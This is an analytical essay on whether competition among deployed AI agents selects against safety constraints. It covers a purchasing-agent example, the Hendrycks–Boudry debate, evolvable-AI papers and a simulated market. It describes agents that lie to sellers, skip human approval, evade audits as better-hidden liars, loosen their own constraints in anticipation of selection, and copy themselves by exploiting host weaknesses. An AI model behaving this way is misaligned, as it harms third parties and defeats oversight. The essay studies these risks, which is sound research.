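# Will competition among deployed AI agents select against safety constraints?

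## How competition could remove a safety constraint

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or messages. Suppose a company uses two agents to buy server parts. Both have the same underlying model, catalogues and budget. The first must get a person's approval before spending anything and may not mislead sellers. The second may buy without approval and may falsely tell a seller that a rival has offered a lower price. After three months, the company drops the agent that saved less and sets up ten copies of the other. If the first agent saved less because it lost bargains while waiting for approval and lost discounts by being honest, all ten copies will lack both rules, even though nobody at the company intended to remove them.

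The two rules are safety constraints, which are limits on what an agent may do, or checks it must pass, intended to prevent harm even when breaking them would help with the task. The company in the example is the deployer, the person or firm that puts an agent to work and chooses its model, instructions and permissions. The developer is the company that trains the agent's model. The disadvantage of a constraint is how much earnings, speed or success the agent loses by keeping it, compared with an otherwise identical agent without it.

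Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and, rather than choose one definition, looked for four properties: the system works with little oversight, breaks a broad goal into steps, changes things outside the conversation, and handles unfamiliar tasks. An agent that only buys server parts would lack the last property, but it could still lose a contract to a less scrupulous rival, which is enough for the argument about competition.

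*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example, similar to the one above, of why approval rules exist. A buyer authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, realises partway through several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the intended limit. If it had asked for confirmation before committing, someone would have caught the mistake. But *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) points out that, while a shopping agent that always buys may overstep its authority, one that always asks puts a substantial burden on a human overseer by handing back every transaction.

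The approval rule mostly protects the deployer, who has reason to keep it as long as the mistakes it catches would cost more than the delays. The honesty rule protects sellers instead. A seller who cuts a price because the agent invented a rival bid suffers external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the agent's deployer nor its customer. Unless the seller finds out, that harm doesn't appear in the deployer's accounts. The honesty rule is therefore probably more fragile, even if both rules lose the agent the same number of deals.

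### Three conditions for selection

Selection is a change in a population that happens because some variants survive and multiply more than others. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differing success), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin explicitly says that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, so genes are not required.

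AI agents on the market differ in their prompts, models and permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that ChatGPT required the user's explicit approval for every action under its permissions policy, with no way to switch this off, while Claude let the user set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Even under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes passed the decision to an automatic AI reviewer without telling the user, and in one case it approved the creation of an email draft by itself. Products also differ in overall autonomy. On a five-level scale, the AI Agent Index (2025) places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. It places agents for business workflows at 1 to 2 during design and 3 to 5 once deployed.

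Some agents earn or save more than others, but competition selects against a safety constraint only if agents with the constraint do worse on average than agents without it. Deployers copy whole agents, so if a company's best negotiator happens to have an approval rule, the rule will spread along with the negotiating skill.

Agents inherit traits through copying. A deployer can duplicate a successful prompt letter for letter, along with its permissions, and a competitor who sees the prompt can imitate it. This is about as faithful as cultural inheritance gets. But if a company adds the same approval rule to every new agent, whether or not the agent it was copied from had the rule, then the rule is not inherited, and the failure of constrained agents in one quarter does not reduce their number in the next.

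These conditions can hold in practice. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small market deliberately built to meet them. The agents differ only in their prompts. When agents go bankrupt, they leave the market, and new agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replace them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that AI systems would come to meet the same conditions in real-world use.

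Economists compared market competition to natural selection long before there were AI agents. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, matched heredity with imitation, mutation with innovation, and natural selection with positive profits. Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, built simulation models of firms on this idea. Alchian noted that a firm survives by doing better than its actual competitors, not an ideal one, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. A safety constraint that slows every agent equally therefore puts none of them at a disadvantage, and selection works against it only while some competitor operates without it.

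### What gets copied and what gets dropped

Lewontin also pointed out that selection can act on units of different sizes, from molecules to populations. A market of AI agents has at least four such units: instructions and permissions, which deployers keep or discard; models, which deployers switch between; deploying firms, which grow, shrink or fail; and developers, which can pay to train new models if their current ones sell well and fall behind if they don't.

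The effect of competition depends heavily on how much agents vary, both in their prompts and in their underlying models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products used three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Many different prompts may be in circulation, but whether a constraint trained into the models survives depends on the decisions and fortunes of a few companies. Such a constraint is harder for a deployer to remove than a line in a prompt. But if one of those companies drops it, a large part of the population changes at once, and a theory of gradual selection among many small competitors is a poor guide to what happens.

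Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles multiply faster than normal ones inside the cell, but a mould that carries only abnormal particles dies, so each pressure limits the other. Something similar could happen to the company with the lying agent. The agent that invents rival bids beats the honest one inside the company every quarter, but a company whose suppliers have learned not to trust its agents may pay more for everything than its competitors do. Which pressure wins depends partly on speed, and this probably puts the honest agent at a disadvantage, because a manager can replace a prompt in a minute while a bad reputation may take years to develop.

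### Selection, adaptation and design

The share of constrained agents can fall without selection. One way is adaptation, in which a single agent or model changes through training, feedback or its own revision of its instructions. Another is deliberate design, as when a manager looks at the figures and deletes the approval rule from every agent at once.

Alchian separates "adapting" from "adopting", and illustrates adoption with an example about wages. Suppose wages rise, and an economist's survey finds that no business has changed the size of its workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average ratio of labour to capital falls anyway. Similarly, the share of agents with approval rules could fall even if every deployer in a market truthfully reported that it had never removed one from any agent.

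Some engineers use this effect on purpose. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents bid for the right to act, and each agent's bid is fixed for life. Agents that bid more than their work brings in eventually go bankrupt, and new agents replace them. This turnover moves the highest surviving bids towards what the best available specialist is worth, without the designers adjusting any bids.

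A company policy against deleting approval rules would stop the manager, but the rules could still disappear because agents that have them keep coming second in the quarterly comparison. To prevent this, the company would have to change what it compares or put the rule into every copy of the agent.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that, at least at first, humans will decide which AI systems get computing resources and hence which lineages grow, so a deployer can always choose to favour the constrained agent. But a deployer who decides on earnings alone has, in effect, left the decision to the market, and even a more careful one sees only how agents behave. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that this is a weakness of human-controlled breeding in general, because tests of behaviour are bad at revealing rare catastrophic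 failures. If an approval rule prevents one disaster in ten thousand purchases, then in most quarters the deployer will see only the delay it causes.

In real markets the three processes happen together. Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, notes that in many evolutionary models in economics, individuals learn, organisations adapt and the environment selects among organisations, all at the same time. AI may make these processes even harder to tell apart. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) raises the possibility that more capable systems will anticipate selection and deliberately change their behaviour. An agent that can predict that low earners will be selected against might loosen its own safety constraints before anyone compares agents' earnings.

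### How fast a share falls

Suppose that in each generation, meaning each round of dropping and copying, every unconstrained agent leaves *g* copies on average and every constrained agent leaves *g*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the cost of the constraint as a fraction. The ratio of constrained to unconstrained agents, which is to say the odds of picking a constrained one, then shrinks by the factor (1 − *c*) every generation:

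odds after *t* generations = starting odds × (1 − *c*)ᵗ

The growth rate *g* cancels out, so the share of constrained agents can fall even while the market grows quickly and their number rises every year. Lewontin similarly observes that two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

A 90% share means odds of 9 to 1, and a 50% share means odds of 1 to 1, so falling from 90% to 50% takes ln 9 / −ln(1 − *c*) generations. Falling from 50% to 10% takes the same number of generations.

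| Cost of the constraint | Generations from 90% to 50% | From 90% to 10% | From 90% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 219 | 437 | 676 |
| 5% | 43 | 86 | 132 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Selection can be much stronger in nature. Lewontin applies essentially the same formula to pollen and cites an evening primrose in which one type of pollen outcompetes another by 2.7 to 1. If nothing counteracts this selection, the inferior type becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. A safety constraint would have to reduce an agent's number of copies by 63% to decline that quickly.

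The length of a generation depends on how often deployers compare and copy agents. The 219 generations for a 1% disadvantage would take a little over four years if the whole market turned over weekly, and about seven months if it turned over daily. But Nelson warns that the biological notion of a generation does not apply easily to technologies, firms or institutions, and deployers do not all review their agents on the same day. The table is therefore more useful for comparing disadvantages of different sizes than for predicting dates.

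It also rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the cost of the constraint stays fixed. This is doubtful for the honesty rule in particular, because once most agents invent rival bids, sellers will stop believing them and lying will gain them less. The second is that there are enough agents for luck to average out. In a firm with a dozen agents, the random variation between good and bad weeks would hide a 1% difference.

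Copying in this model is also exact, and small departures from that can change the result completely. Suppose deployers restore the constraint in one of every hundred copies that lack it. If constrained agents are copied 5% less often than others, their share then settles at 20% (the restoration rate divided by the copying disadvantage) instead of falling to zero. If the disadvantage is below 1%, the constraint spreads to the whole population. Accidental losses, such as when someone shortens a prompt and drops the rule, speed up the constraint's decline.

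Finally, this scenario has no fines or lawsuits for harm and no customers who prefer a careful agent. Any of these could reduce the competitive disadvantage of a safety constraint or turn it into an advantage.

### Where the cost comes from

The arithmetic takes *c* as given, but the same approval rule may barely hurt a competitor in one market and ruin it in another. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has an account of competitive pressure that helps explain why. He defines it as how much a competitor's chance of winning rises as it invests more in winning, while its rivals' investment stays the same. There is no such pressure in a lottery, where effort changes nothing, or for a competitor so far ahead or behind that a bit more effort makes no difference. The pressure can be high when competitors are closely matched and investment readily improves performance.

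Suppose a firm competing for a $100,000 contract has $1,000 to spend either on reviewing its agent's deals or on making the agent faster. If the faster agent would raise the firm's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, moving the money from review to speed would bring in $3,000 on average, so the firm will keep the review only if it values it at more than $3,000. For a firm with a large lead, whose chance would rise from 95% to 95.1%, moving the money would bring in only $100 on average. A modest concern for safety would be enough for the second firm to keep the review, but not the first.

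One competitor's gain here is another's loss. If two evenly matched firms both move their $1,000 from review to speed, each has the same 50% chance of winning the contract as before, but neither has a review. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor weakens a safeguard because its rivals do, and most of them end up worse off.

Competition often makes products safer, since people pay extra for safe cars and safe cots, so one objection is that it undermines safety only when the harm falls on outsiders. Dafoe agrees that such harm can make a race much worse but does not think it necessary, because someone in a close contest may rationally accept more risk to themselves in order to keep up. Dafoe also suggests reserving the word "safety" for the part that does not help anyone win, since competition will produce the rest. This answers the objection, but it makes the claim that competition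 fails to produce safety close to true by definition. The interesting question is then how much of what people ordinarily call safety does not help anyone win.

Competition can also spread a safeguard if it helps its owner win. In a race to the top, stronger safeguards win customers, investors or access to markets, so rivals copy them. The arithmetic above still applies, except that the safeguard now increases the number of copies an agent leaves. If honest agents left 5% more copies than dishonest ones because sellers offered them better terms, their share of the market would grow from 10% to half in about 45 generations.

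## The argument from natural selection and the reply from domestication

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among AI systems will favour those that behave selfishly, and that people will lose control of them as a result. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that a breeder can get obedience as easily as aggression. The dispute is mostly about whether AI could dominate humanity. But one of Hendrycks's premises concerns rules like the two the purchasing company lost, and that premise may hold even if the rest of his argument fails.

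### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks (2024) presents the argument in three steps on a lecture slide: natural selection produces selfish behaviour; it may become a dominant force in AI development; and future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

An agent is "selfish" in this sense if it helps its own information (its code, weights or instructions) spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has any motive to do so. Suppose a firm runs one AI system that is easy to switch off and another that its daily operations depend on. When the firm cuts costs, it will probably switch off the first. After many such decisions, most of the surviving systems will be hard to switch off, even if none of them wants to survive.

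Hendrycks thinks AI development easily meets Lewontin's three conditions. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something from its predecessors if its developer reuses their data and training methods.

People could still counteract selection, so Hendrycks also argues that competition weakens their ability to do so. Companies hand decisions to agents because agents are cheaper and faster. Overseers check everything at first but stop after months without an error, and firms that hold back lose to their competitors. The evidence is mostly historical. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Developers have since moved to deep learning, in which a system learns from data and nobody can fully explain what it has learned.

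This history is weaker evidence about safety constraints than about transparency. Developers gave up readable rules for an enormous gain in performance that they did not know how to get any other way. A deployer who drops an approval rule may gain only 1%, so the developers' choice is a poor guide to what deployers will do.

As for selfishness, Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons animals help one another will protect people from AI systems. Animals help their relatives, and they help partners who can return the favour. AI systems are not our relatives, and systems far more capable than humans would gain little by trading favours with us. This part of the argument concerns future systems, because a purchasing agent today depends on people for its budget, computing power and the goods it buys.

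### The advantage of having more options

The premise about rules doesn't require superhuman agents. Hendrycks imagines that firms will give their agents goals and side-constraints, which limit how an agent may pursue its goal. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible firm tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may seldom break the law, but occasionally it will find a profitable crime that the first agent has to pass up. Because the second agent has more options, it should do better.

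If an agent always picks the item it judges best, adding items to its list can't make its pick worse, as long as it judges them correctly and nobody treats it differently because of what is on the list.

Suppose two purchasing agents each make 100 purchases a month, and only one is allowed to lie. If lying about a rival bid would save $1,000 on five of those purchases, that agent saves $5,000 more a month. Now suppose sellers detect one lie in five, and each detected lie costs the deployer $10,000. A lie then costs $2,000 on average and saves only $1,000. But an agent that accounts for this will stop lying and then earn as much as the honest one. Punishment can therefore cancel the advantage of a weaker constraint, but it makes the weaker constraint a disadvantage only if the agent misjudges the risk. Hendrycks's version of the premise already allows for this, since it includes agents that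 risk getting caught only when the fines don't exceed the profits.

Other people's distrust can have a larger effect. If sellers know that an agent may lie, they have no reason to believe its truthful reports of a rival's offer, and they may quote it higher prices to be safe. An extra $50 on each of the 100 purchases would cancel the $5,000 gain. With any larger surcharge, the agent would be better off unable to lie, even in months when it tells no lies. But this requires sellers to tell the two agents apart, and they cannot read a line in a private prompt. So the premise is most plausible when the victims don't find out, or find out but have to keep dealing with the agent.

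### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions are too weak for us to predict from them which traits will spread. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which populations are more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly success varies with small changes in design, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply without varying. Empires are also marginal because they grow and shrink but don't clearly reproduce.

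AI development differs from the standard biological cases. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas most genetic changes are small. Companies also borrow from their rivals, so lines of descent mix. Boudry and Friederich think this borrowing weakens natural selection, but that is doubtful. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out, bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from quite different lineages, without waiting for the right mutation. A profitable prompt without an honesty rule could spread between companies in a similar way.

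For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that intelligent people direct the process, deciding which variations to try and, more importantly, which to keep. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and regain control of their breeding have gone feral.

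By the same test, AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. They gave the example of GPT-4, which was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. The example is now somewhat dated, because AI systems play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors, according to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. But humans still control reproduction, because they decide which of these successors to run.

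Domestication can produce the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Such breeding satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes dog breeding but draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

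The reply from domestication is right that selection alone does not imply selfishness. But the natural selection argument's premise about side-constraints holds even when people choose the agents deliberately, as long as they reward results that weaker constraints make possible. A company that ranks its purchasing agents by savings, for example, also rewards savings that an agent achieves because its constraints are weaker.

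Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". Some breeders have deliberately bred vicious dogs. Similarly, an army that selected AI systems for lethality would have complete control over their reproduction and would use that control to make them dangerous.

They also consider an AI system that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They answer that such a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply about secret ambitions, but the lying purchasing agent needs no ambition. It also doesn't have to fool its deployer, who sees a discount and may never ask how the agent got it.

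The two sides largely agree about feral AI. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect the selfish agents that Hendrycks fears to evolve. But they add that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind.

### Aircraft and reactors

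Competing breeders may end up with animals that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich take this possibility seriously and look at two older technologies to see whether competition made them more dangerous.

Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Advances in physics and engineering helped, as did government regulation, but airlines also used their safety records to win customers. Neglecting safety could also ruin an airline. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

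Nuclear safety standards rose for decades, although early critics had predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would weaken them. Nuclear energy now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than almost any other source, even counting accidents.

These two successes probably had different causes. Airline passengers share the danger with the crew, so they have their own reason to choose a careful airline. A reactor accident can harm neighbours who never bought any of its electricity, and customers far away have little reason to pay more to protect them, so reactor safety depended more on regulation. A purchasing agent's honesty rule is more like the reactor's safeguards, because the sellers it protects don't choose the agent.

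Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think nuclear safety rules became excessive and held the industry back. Even a rule that binds every reactor equally can make nuclear power more expensive than coal or gas. An entire industry may therefore keep a safeguard but lose market share to a substitute with fewer safeguards. Something similar could happen if a law required approval rules for AI agents and sellers responded by offering software just outside the legal definition of an agent.

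Boudry and Friederich concede two ways in which AI may be harder to regulate than either technology. One is its wide range of uses. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and regulators can write rules for each. The possible harms from general-purpose AI range from help with biological weapons to systems that seize computing power, and nobody can list them all in advance. They reply that this range of uses will also bring many kinds of testing and regulation, all applied by people with some foresight. They say these efforts might fail to make AI safe, but give no reason to expect AI to become selfish.

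The other problem is that engineers understand deep learning systems much less well than they understand reactors and aircraft. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders had the same problem for most of history, since they knew nothing about DNA. Some of their experiments went wrong, as when breeding reactivated a dormant gene and made potato varieties poisonous, but people were still doing the selecting.

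A farmer who selects potatoes for yield and cannot see the poison in them may lose a harmless variety without wanting a harmful one. Similarly, a deployer who selects agents for savings and cannot see how they bargain may lose a safety constraint without wanting an unsafe agent.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The argument resumed in April 2026, when two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception even among very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution in which programs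 copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them.

This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that ecosystem evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. (PNAS published a shorter version of his reply as "Domesticated, not feral", and Quillette had already published a magazine version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).) Müller and colleagues had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a language model rewrites coding agents and the successful versions go on to produce more. Boudry replies that humans wrote the coding tests that decide which versions succeed, so this is still breeding.

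For agents in a market, the more important dispute is over whether breeding keeps people in control. Cattle breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from one author's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says people will select AI for intelligence, which will make it better at deceiving them. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which after decades of improvement play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard. A purchasing agent gets better at bargaining partly by learning to predict what sellers will believe, which also makes it better at deceiving them.

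The summary also warns that imperfect attempts to control reproduction select for whatever evades them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a company has 80 honest purchasing agents and 20 liars, and an audit detects the cruder half of the liars. The company deletes those ten and replaces them with copies of its best earners, which are likely to be the liars that passed. If so, it again has 80 honest agents and 20 liars, but the audit now detects none of the liars, and the managers may well conclude that the audit has worked. The effect depends on copies inheriting the survivors' way of lying. If the audit caught liars by chance, it would not select for better liars.

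Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, also doubt that anyone controls the selection of AI systems. When developers publish their models' weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A developer may select for docility, and later users may then select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders are still breeders. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central programme either, and their varied preferences produced many breeds.

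Having many deployers is reassuring only if they want different things. People wanted dogs for many purposes, but companies that deploy purchasing agents nearly all want to pay less. If they all choose agents by the same test, having more companies doesn't protect a safety constraint that lowers an agent's score.

Boudry offers some evidence that the market already favours safety. Companies, regulators and customers press for obedient and helpful systems, and laboratories retrain models that appear to deceive. Boudry also cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart's observation that successive models score better on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is good evidence that the market discourages behaviour that developers and customers notice and dislike, but much weaker evidence that it discourages harm to a seller they never meet.

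In July 2026 Müller and colleagues repeated their worry that behavioural tests miss rare catastrophes, and added that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, in some experiments by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They don't attribute this to evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

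Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that delay can also cause harm. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about how near the danger is.

On testing, Boudry again answers that dog breeders judged animals by their behaviour for millennia. But a deployer can copy an AI agent with a hidden flaw thousands of times before the flaw first shows, so it could harm many more people than a single dangerous dog could.

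Boudry's account of deception is even less convincing. A moth's deceptive markings help spread its genes if they fool predators. Boudry argues that a deployed language model is different because "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone". This is false in the case of the purchasing company, which made ten copies of an agent because its lies saved money. The agent may have no drives, but selection doesn't require them, since a moth's genes have none either.

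### Measuring the danger

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter PNAS published a few days after that reply, Rana and Singh (2026) discuss how regulators could use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. They propose assessing whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, how they vary, what selects among them, and what the system can reach through browsers, cloud services and other tools. They would tie release decisions to explicit thresholds, such as a ban on agents that deploy themselves without supervision or acquire cloud computing on their own.

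The purchasing company's agents have four of the five properties: they vary, pass on their prompts, are selected by how much they save, and can spend money. They lack only the ability to create new instances, because a manager does that for them. A ban on unsupervised self-deployment would therefore not affect this process.

Rana and Singh also propose a more helpful measure, which is for developers of high-impact agent systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and deployment settings. Even though nobody had decided to delete the honesty rule, the company could use these records to discover that the rule had disappeared in March and which agent the copies came from, but someone would still have to want to restore it.

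### What a formal model adds

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models. Cowen wanted a model in which people will, at least for a while, reproduce the AI systems that please them, since most people don't want ruthless assistants. He also wanted the model to include people's ability to use contracts to give AI systems incentives, as they do with human employees.

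The model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* includes something close to Cowen's first feature. AI systems design their successors, while humans control fitness, which means how much computing power each system's descendants receive. Without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise and can fall towards zero, because a system may keep designing worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself, the population converges on the highest fitness it can reach.

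Selection can harm the humans in control. If a system's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success in deceiving its evaluators, selection will favour both. The proposed remedy is to reward performance on a well-defined, objective task instead of relying on human judgement. That would protect the evaluators, but it might not protect anyone else. For example, the amount of money saved on server parts is an objective measure, but an agent can increase it by lying to sellers.

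The model only partly meets Cowen's demand because it leaves out contracts, competing deployers, and communication among AI systems. Adding contracts would not necessarily preserve the honesty rule, because a contract that perfectly aligned an agent with its deployer would make the agent exactly as honest as the deployer wanted.

The paper also reviews the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory that helps to show what breeders can change. Let *z* be 1 for an agent with a constraint and 0 for an agent without it, so that the average of *z* is the constrained share of the population. Let *f* be the number of copies an agent leaves, and *f̄* the average of *f*. Then

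change in share = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average change in *z* from an agent to its copies

The covariance is negative if constrained agents leave fewer copies than others. The other term is an average over all the copies and covers rules that people add or drop during copying. Suppose 90% of agents have an approval rule and leave 5% fewer copies than the rest. Selection then lowers the share of agents with the rule by about 0.47 percentage points in one generation. The company could keep the share at 90% by adding the rule to 4.5% of the copies that would otherwise lack it.

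The equation is the same whether a farmer, a manager or a bankruptcy court decides which agents survive. Domestication matters because a person who controls the copying can change either term. Boudry and Friederich consider control over selection more important. But a company may find it easier to add a safety constraint to the copies than to change how it selects, because it can then keep favoring agents that save money.

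### Losing a constraint under human control

A deployer that fully controls how its agents reproduce can still breed out a safety constraint if the constraint costs money and the deployer keeps the agents that earn or save the most. This can happen even if no agent escapes, copies itself or wants anything. If breaking the constraint harms others and the deployer doesn't pay for the harm, it has no financial reason to stop.

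Boudry nearly concedes this in answering Müller and colleagues. Boudry writes that people may well breed AI systems for harmful traits, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but that the harm "derives from human intentions like profit-making, not from blind evolution". This is a reasonable account of the cause, but it doesn't refute Hendrycks's premise about weaker side-constraints where the breeders compete for profit and somebody else bears the harm.

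Darwin, as Boudry and Friederich recount, placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and blind natural selection. A farmer who keeps the best animals each year may gradually change the breed without planning to. The purchasing company selected its agents in the same way and did not intend the harm, whereas a tobacco company might.

Human control does make the loss easier to reverse. A manager can put the honesty rule back into the prompt, while no one can remove antibiotic resistance from bacteria by instruction. But if sellers still could not tell honest agents from liars, the company would then pay $5,000 a month more than a competitor whose agents kept inventing rival bids.

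## A simulated market in which failing agents are replaced by copies of successful ones

Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market that works much like the imaginary purchasing company. Twenty agents answer arithmetic questions for pay. They all use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but have different system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model before each question. An agent goes bankrupt when its balance falls below zero, and its replacement gets a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

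Each run lasts 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents get the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The model's separate thinking mode is off, so an agent can work through the problem only in the text it writes out. Sonnet 4.6 also rewords the copied prompts, and its instructions let it "add or remove constraints". A line in a prompt can therefore disappear during copying even if agents without it earn no more than agents with it.

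### Two payment rules

Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and receives 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer also brings a fine of 500. In the token market nobody checks the answers, but agents pay one unit for every token they write. (A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token.)

Agents initially lost about the same amount under the two rules. In round 1 they got 37% of the sums right, so in the accuracy market they lost an average of 215 units. In the token market they wrote 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units. An agent that loses 209 units every round goes bankrupt in round 5. One that writes 160 tokens per answer loses only 60 units a round and lasts until round 17, and one that writes fewer than 100 makes a profit. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if it gets 80% of its answers right,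 because it pays a fine of 500 units in one round out of five.

Rewording might change the agents' behaviour even without selection. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen ones. They ran each of the three conditions ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Agents replaced per round | Founding lines left at the end |
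|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 | 6.7 |

The accuracy market went from 37% to 94% with only about 19 replacements per run, fewer than the number of agents it started with. At 94%, an agent earns 70 units a round, so bankruptcies become rare. In the token market, bankruptcies never stopped, because the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end. Some of the "most profitable" agents there may have been losing money more slowly than the rest, which, on Alchian's account, is enough to survive.

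The prompts changed as one would expect. In the accuracy market, they came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, one late prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included the line "Silence is mandatory".

The neutral condition weakens some of these results, because accuracy rose by 29 points there without any selection, about half the rise in the accuracy market. This drift could be chance, since there were only ten runs. The neutral condition also replaced agents more than twice as often as the accuracy market did, giving rewording more chances to change them. The accuracy market still ended with significantly higher accuracy than the neutral condition, but not significantly higher token use, so its agents might have become wordier even without selection. The collapse in the token market is the most secure result, because selection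 there worked against any tendency of the rewording to make agents more careful.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy was an unpriced trait in the token market, meaning that agents earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. But agents that wrote more tended to get more answers right, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model rather than from either payment rule. Sonnet 4.6 mostly guesses when it multiplies five-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

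Biologists call features that change together for such a reason correlated traits. Breeders have long had trouble with them. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* describes how faster growth in turkeys goes with leg disorders and poorer walking. Livestock industries historically concentrated on the most profitable traits, and *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* links this to a decline in reproduction and welfare. Breeders did not intend these problems, just as the token market did not reward mistakes.

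The Price equation shows how this works. Let *x* be the number of tokens an agent writes per answer and *z* its accuracy. Suppose the number of copies it leaves depends only on *x*, so that each extra token lowers that number by a fraction *b* of the average. Then

change in average accuracy due to selection = −*b* × Cov(*x*, *z*)

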